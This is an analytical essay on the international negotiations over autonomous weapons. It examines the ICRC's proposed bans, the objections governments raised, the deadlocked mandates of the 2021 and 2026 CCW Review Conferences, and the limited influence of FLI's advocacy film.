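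The boundary of the anti-personnel ban is least clear for a munition that homes on a crewed vehicle. The ICRC's 2021 paper contrasts weapons that target persons directly with weapons that target "unmanned military objects such as missiles", and a tank with four people inside fits neither category. Read literally, the phrase "apply force against persons" covers a weapon that strikes an occupied tank. But Maurer gave tanks as an example of a permitted target, and the December 2025 text bans only weapons that "target humans directly", so the anti-personnel ban would not protect the crew, and the limits on other weapons would apply instead. A footnote in the 2021 paper quotes an acknowledgement, from an earlier study by the ICRC and the Stockholm institute SIPRI, that the ethical concerns could extend to inhabited military targets.

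Trucks and buses are less suitable targets for autonomous weapons than tanks. Maurer described a weapon that mistakes civilian buses for troop transports and begins striking every bus over a wide area. Under the ICRC's reading of existing law, activating a weapon that targets troop carriers is already an indiscriminate attack if nearby civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, which would exclude a requisitioned civilian truck even while it is carrying soldiers to the front.

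The ICRC's example of an opaque weapon is one whose targeting parameters change through machine learning while it is in use. The ban on unpredictable weapons would cover such a weapon even if it attacked only tanks. The threshold for "sufficiently" predictable is less clear. Learning that affects only navigation would presumably be acceptable, since the ICRC is concerned with changes that affect the use of force. A model that engineers train beforehand and then freeze is harder to classify, because it does not change during the attack but its users may still be unable to explain what it does. The December 2025 text lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" among those likely to be unpredictable. On a strict reading, that could include much of the AI guidance that armies now want.

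### Objections to the ban

The target limits discussed at the 2021 talks would have allowed autonomous weapons to target only military objects, not people. Argentina, Palestine and the Philippines supported the limits. According to Bruun, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland disputed that they were legally feasible. A likely difficulty is that the limits would forbid some attacks that are lawful with other weapons, because humanitarian law allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants, and also a bridge or hotel that the enemy is using.

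The ICRC answers that weapons treaties have often gone further than the general rules of war, as the landmine ban did. This is a good reply to the claim that governments cannot adopt such a rule, but it does not prove that the law already requires one. On that point, the ICRC wrote only that lawful use against people was "difficult to envisage".

Limiting targets to military objects would exclude people without mentioning them, and the experts' draft took this approach in 2025. Stop Killer Robots, formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wanted an explicit rule. In *CCW GGE Meeting, 3-7 March 2025* (2025), it welcomed the attempt but argued that valid human targets are immensely harder to identify than tanks or munitions, and that the draft did not address bias. Human Rights Watch had raised the problem of bias in 2021, arguing that flawed data already lead civilian algorithms to disadvantage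 some groups and that a target profile for people could do the same with lethal results. Russia and the United States thought it premature to include bias in the expert group's recommendations.

The United States argued that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and protect soldiers, and so in some instances improve ethical standards. France, Japan and Russia joined it in arguing that humanitarian law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that handing some tasks to machines may improve compliance with it.

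The ICRC replied that it is wrong to compare machines with humans, because humans fight in both cases. It said the choice is between using a weapon against a target they have chosen and using one against targets they have not. It added that a ban would still let armies use new technology to make other weapons more precise. Its claim that autonomous weapons "actually weaken precision and accuracy" went too far, since such a weapon may accurately hit a target its user would not have chosen. The ICRC has a strong argument about target selection, but it offered no data on how accurately the weapons hit what they select, and the United States could be right about that in particular cases.

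Many governments and campaigners preferred to start from meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch proposed a general duty to maintain such control, a ban on systems that by their nature operate without it, and a separate ban on systems that target people. It treats the weapons the ICRC calls unpredictable as weapons that lack meaningful human control.

Replacing the anti-personnel ban with the control test would have the advantage of covering attacks on objects, including gas stations, but the test is vague. The majority in the 2021 talks favored the term "human control", but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those who opposed it, and delegates also debated "judgement" and "involvement". A formula in the chair's paper rejected only systems designed to operate outside any human command. Moyes criticized it because switching a weapon on is arguably a form of command, and nobody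 would build a weapon that the formula ruled out. He thought a workable definition would have to require that users understand the weapon, that it functions reliably, and that they can limit it in time and space.

Those parts closely resemble the ICRC's limits. The anti-personnel ban is easier to apply than a requirement for human control, because it depends on what the weapon is for, while a government can always claim that its officers were in control. But the chair's paper omitted the ban. Article 36's *Statement on ethical considerations on autonomous weapons*, delivered on 1 October 2021, objected to the omission and defended the ban as a precaution based largely on ethics.

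### The restatements of 2025 and 2026

In an October 2025 paper, the ICRC kept the same recommendations but changed its argument for them. The paper set aside ethics, accountability, police use and proliferation as "beyond the scope" and relied on existing humanitarian law. This was probably a better way to address governments that accept the law but dislike arguments about dignity. It also moved the ICRC further from FLI's reasons for wanting the ban.

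The ICRC argues that because no human intervenes after activation, the user must determine in advance that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it and wherever or whenever it happens while the weapon is active. It considers this feasible only under strict constraints. It adds that using anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognize surrender or injury, especially in swarms, may amount to denying quarter, the crime of fighting so as to leave no survivors.

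The ICRC argues that a treaty is needed even though existing law already forbids much of what it would ban. It says that governments disagree about what the law requires, and that each state's own legal review of its weapons cannot settle the disagreement.

The December 2025 version added an executive summary and editorial changes but kept the substance the same. The summary states that a new instrument "must prohibit" both unpredictable and anti-personnel autonomous weapons, whereas in 2021 the ICRC had written that prohibitions would be the best way to rule them out. In April 2026, the ICRC (2026) warned again that the constraints on where armed forces use autonomous weapons, and against what, were loosening.

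## The Review Conference: how consensus produced a mandate to keep talking

The Group of Governmental Experts held its last session of 2021 from 2 to 8 December, and the Review Conference was due to act on its recommendations the following week. The experts had met for 20 days since August, more than in any earlier year, according to Bruun, but they made no recommendation about the future of the talks. Delegates therefore had to work out a new mandate during the conference.

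### The experts' last session

The group's chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, issued a draft report on 22 November, eight days before FLI released its film. He wanted the parties to set down what they had agreed so far in a political declaration and to give the experts a new task. Bruun quotes the task as working toward an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems", while Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* gives it as "negotiate an instrument". Both may be accurate, since *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament program of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, lists four versions of the draft. An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding document. Pecsteen encouraged delegations to accept some "constructive ambiguity".

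India, Turkey and the United States thought the declaration was premature because the draft went further than anything the group had agreed on. They wanted to build it on past consensus, such as the 11 guiding principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico answered that a declaration repeating those principles would ignore the progress of the past few years.

The new mandate was more contentious. Many delegations wanted it to authorize negotiations on a legally binding instrument. The United States objected that the word "instrument" implied a treaty and so prejudged the outcome, and it promoted a voluntary code of conduct instead. Russia rejected the chair's plan altogether and wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged.

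Russia argued that international humanitarian law already deals adequately with autonomous weapons. It was open to a manual or compendium explaining how that law applies, and Portugal and Britain also saw value in a compendium. Palestine and the Philippines worried that such a document would give the impression that existing law was enough. Russia's position also had a practical weakness, because governments disagreed about what existing law requires. Austria and Brazil, unlike Russia, thought it requires judgments that people cannot delegate to a machine.

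On the last day the group cut the substance from its report. One of the few remaining paragraphs records that the experts had considered different proposals, "but no consensus was reached". Pecsteen turned the deleted material into a chairperson's summary, which carried much less weight because he alone was responsible for it.

### The week of the conference

The conference opened on 13 December under the French ambassador Yann Hwang. UN Secretary-General António Guterres sent a message asking governments for "an ambitious plan" to move quickly toward a ban on weapons that choose and kill people by themselves. Peter Maurer repeated the ICRC's recommendations, including the rule that appeared in FLI's film.

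The parties dealt with autonomous weapons in Main Committee II, one of two committees that met alongside the plenary. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* dates the committee's drafts to 14, 16 and 17 December. Acheson (2021), in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate*, reported on 16 December that closed informal consultations had produced a compromise that did not include a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

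Delegations must have settled this compromise at the Review Conference, because the expert group had finished on 8 December without recommending a mandate. Bruun credits the group with the agreement, an understandable mistake because the group is open to every party and reports to the same governments. According to a later account from SIPRI, which also published Bruun's, the conference inherited little of substance "except a proposal for a new GGE mandate", so some of the wording may have started with the experts.

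The conference adopted the mandate on 17 December, and the UN's *Final document of the 6th Review Conference* (2022), numbered CCW/CONF.VI/11, followed in April. The *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) quotes the decision from that document, under which the group was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the example of the convention's existing protocols, "and other options related to the normative and operational framework". The group would meet for ten days in 2022, although most delegations had wanted 15 or 20.

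The existing protocols are legally binding, so a government that wanted a treaty could read the reference to them as permission to draft another. "Possible measures" and "other options" are broad enough to cover almost anything else. In 2022, eleven states submitted a draft Protocol VI, while the United States and five allies submitted principles and good practices. The group's report lists the view "that no further legal measures are needed" alongside proposals for new law.

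Nearly every delegation that spoke on 16 December regretted the text, and most said they would accept it only in a spirit of compromise. Austria doubted that something was better than nothing on so urgent a matter, and warned that such a broad mandate could lead to protracted discussion. Palestine argued that postponing action favored weapons developers by giving them time to work before any rules existed. Cuba had made a similar point earlier in the week about nuclear weapons, which countries built first and have tried to abolish ever since. Palestine and Sierra Leone both expected the global south to suffer most, since armies would probably test and use the weapons there.

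The United States replied that disappointment is not the same as failure, and that a lack of consensus does not mean multilateralism is eroding. It described multilateralism as recognizing differences and continuing to work until everyone can agree. The argument has some merit, because a treaty won't restrain the armies of the main military powers if they refuse to join it. But it depends on the differences narrowing, and a government that is developing the weapons loses nothing by waiting. Acheson, who supports a ban, called the blocking states' behavior "bullying" and reported that Russia had objected even to mentions of the chair's summary.

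### Who blocked negotiations, and how many states wanted them

Three days after the conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for the result. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* singled out the United States and Russia, as did Klare (2022) in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. Bruun, writing about the experts' session, reports that many delegations saw Russia in particular as the obstacle. Stop Killer Robots, writing about the same session, also blamed Britain and India. SIPRI's later account of the session mentions India and Cuba in particular among the states that objected to most of the draft.

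Much of this disagreement arises because the writers were answering different questions. Human Rights Watch named governments that would not let treaty negotiations begin, whereas Bruun described who had obstructed the chair's compromise. Russia rejected the chair's plan for a new mandate outright, while the United States argued over its wording. A state could also want new law and still object to a particular draft. Cuba, for example, had called for a treaty.

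Russia's opposition was enough to stop a negotiating mandate, but it was probably not the only obstacle. Even if Russia had given in, the United States would still have objected to the word "instrument", and India also favored renewing the old mandate. A consensus rule lets a reluctant government keep quiet while another objects, so the public record may understate the opposition.

Before the conference, Article 36 had warned campaigners that a "blame game" would make it harder to build partnerships later. It also saw no point in complaining about the procedure. It wanted supportive governments to use the week to jointly call for negotiations, whatever mandate the conference produced.

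The frustration extended beyond supporters of a treaty. On the closing day, Switzerland read a joint statement for 16 states, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*. Bruun quotes them as saying that governments that invoke a veto "should do so responsibly and seldom". Ten of the 16, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, are not on Human Rights Watch's list of countries calling for new law.

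That list has 40 names. Stop Killer Robots put the number at 68 in the same week. Human Rights Watch counted countries individually and added that dozens more had endorsed the goal through regional groups and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries. Stop Killer Robots didn't name the countries, but its count probably included some that had spoken only through a group.

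The number of supporters depends heavily on how such groups are counted. Bruun counts all 55 members of the African Union as supporters, which alone would take the list of 40 past 80. The list of 40 also involves some judgment. It includes China, which wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, and leaves out Uruguay, which belonged to a group of 13 countries that argued for a treaty.

Forty states would be just under a third of the convention's 125 parties, and 68 would be a narrow majority, assuming all of them were parties. The campaigners' claim that most countries wanted negotiations therefore depends on counting group statements. The claim is reasonable, but a government commits itself to less when it lets a bloc speak for it than when it makes the demand in its own name.

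### FLI in Geneva and the influence of the film

FLI sent Mark Brakel, its director of European policy, to the conference. Reaching Critical Will lists FLI among the speakers in the general debate on 14 December and the closing session on 17 December. In FLI's December newsletter, Jones wrote that the organization had hoped the experts would accept the ICRC's position. He thought the film's audience and press coverage placed it "well to influence United Nations delegates" at the conference. He was writing before the conference ended, so he did not assess the result. FLI stayed involved with the convention, and the UN lists it as a participant in the experts' 2022 meetings.

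Little evidence suggests that the film affected the decision. The chair had proposed his "instrument" before the film's release, and the mandate that the parties adopted does not mention weapons that target people. Russia and the United States had put their positions in writing months earlier, and neither dropped its opposition to a treaty. Bruun, Acheson and Human Rights Watch do not mention the film in their accounts of the talks. Some delegates may well have watched and liked it, but the campaign needed to persuade the governments that were blocking a treaty.

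The Netherlands is the most promising case for some influence. Jones reports that the Dutch newspaper *NRC Handelsblad* quoted Brakel in an article when the Dutch government "changed its position on autonomous weapons". He does not say what the change was or credit the film with it. In September, Dutch diplomats were still disputing that a rule against targeting people was legally feasible, and on 20 December Human Rights Watch did not count the country as a treaty supporter. *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (Moyes, 2022) also names the Netherlands among the governments that still called the convention the only "appropriate forum".

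Governments rarely change a policy like this within a few weeks of a film's release. Brakel's lobbying is a more plausible influence, but his appearance in a newspaper article is not evidence that he persuaded anyone.

*Advancing work against weapons at the CCW Review Conference* (Acheson, 2021) reports that on the conference's opening day, Stop Killer Robots and Amnesty International gave Hwang a petition with more than 17,000 signatures. FLI had not organized the petition but had promoted it, so the film may have added some names. But even if every signature had come from the 10 million viewers FLI claimed, fewer than one in 500 viewers would have signed. FLI's 2015 open letter had attracted more signatures without a film.

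### The General Assembly and the Seventh Review Conference

On the last day of the 2021 conference, Brazil, Chile and Mexico said they were willing to consider a route outside the convention. Klare pointed to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide, and to the treaty banning nuclear weapons as a precedent. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, which shows that powers that object can stay out of a treaty made without them. The experts' meetings in 2022 gave treaty supporters another reason to look elsewhere. The chair proposed a short set of substantive points, and Russia effectively vetoed progress, according to Moyes.

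Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that in October 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's new president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on governments to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026. Austria and 43 co-sponsors took a resolution on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly, and 164 states supported it, according to the ICRC. Support has been steady since, with 163 states voting for the fourth such resolution in committee in October 2026. These votes show widespread concern, but they are not binding, and the Assembly has not opened treaty negotiations.

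In 2023, the parties to the convention agreed that their experts should draw up elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted by Reaching Critical Will) and report to the Seventh Review Conference. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported that Guterres and Spoljaric had renewed their appeal ahead of that conference, which they said offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules.

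The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ran over into the early hours of Saturday the 21st. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument, 30 more than in 2021 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The convention now has 128 parties (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). If all 98 were parties, they would have won a vote under the two-thirds rule Rosert had proposed.

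The proposal's supporters needed consensus, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how they bargained most of the proposal away. It began as a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two on Saturday morning, they had given up the commitment to a protocol and were asking only to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by half past three delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions and restrictions.

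| Mandate | The experts' task | Legal force of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, adopted | Consider, clarify and possibly develop aspects of the normative and operational framework | Not specified |
| Late 2021, chair's draft | "negotiate an instrument" | Open, though the United States thought the wording pointed to a treaty |
| December 2021, adopted | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | Open, with the existing protocols as one example |
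| November 2026, adopted | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Undecided |

The parties have accepted the word "instrument", which the United States resisted in 2021, but not the word "negotiate". This is some progress, since elaborating an instrument means drafting one in UN usage, and the experts now have a single text to produce. But any party, including Russia and the United States, can still prevent that text from becoming a treaty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate binding rules. Tegmark, for FLI, called the result "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years", similar to what Austria had warned of in 2021.
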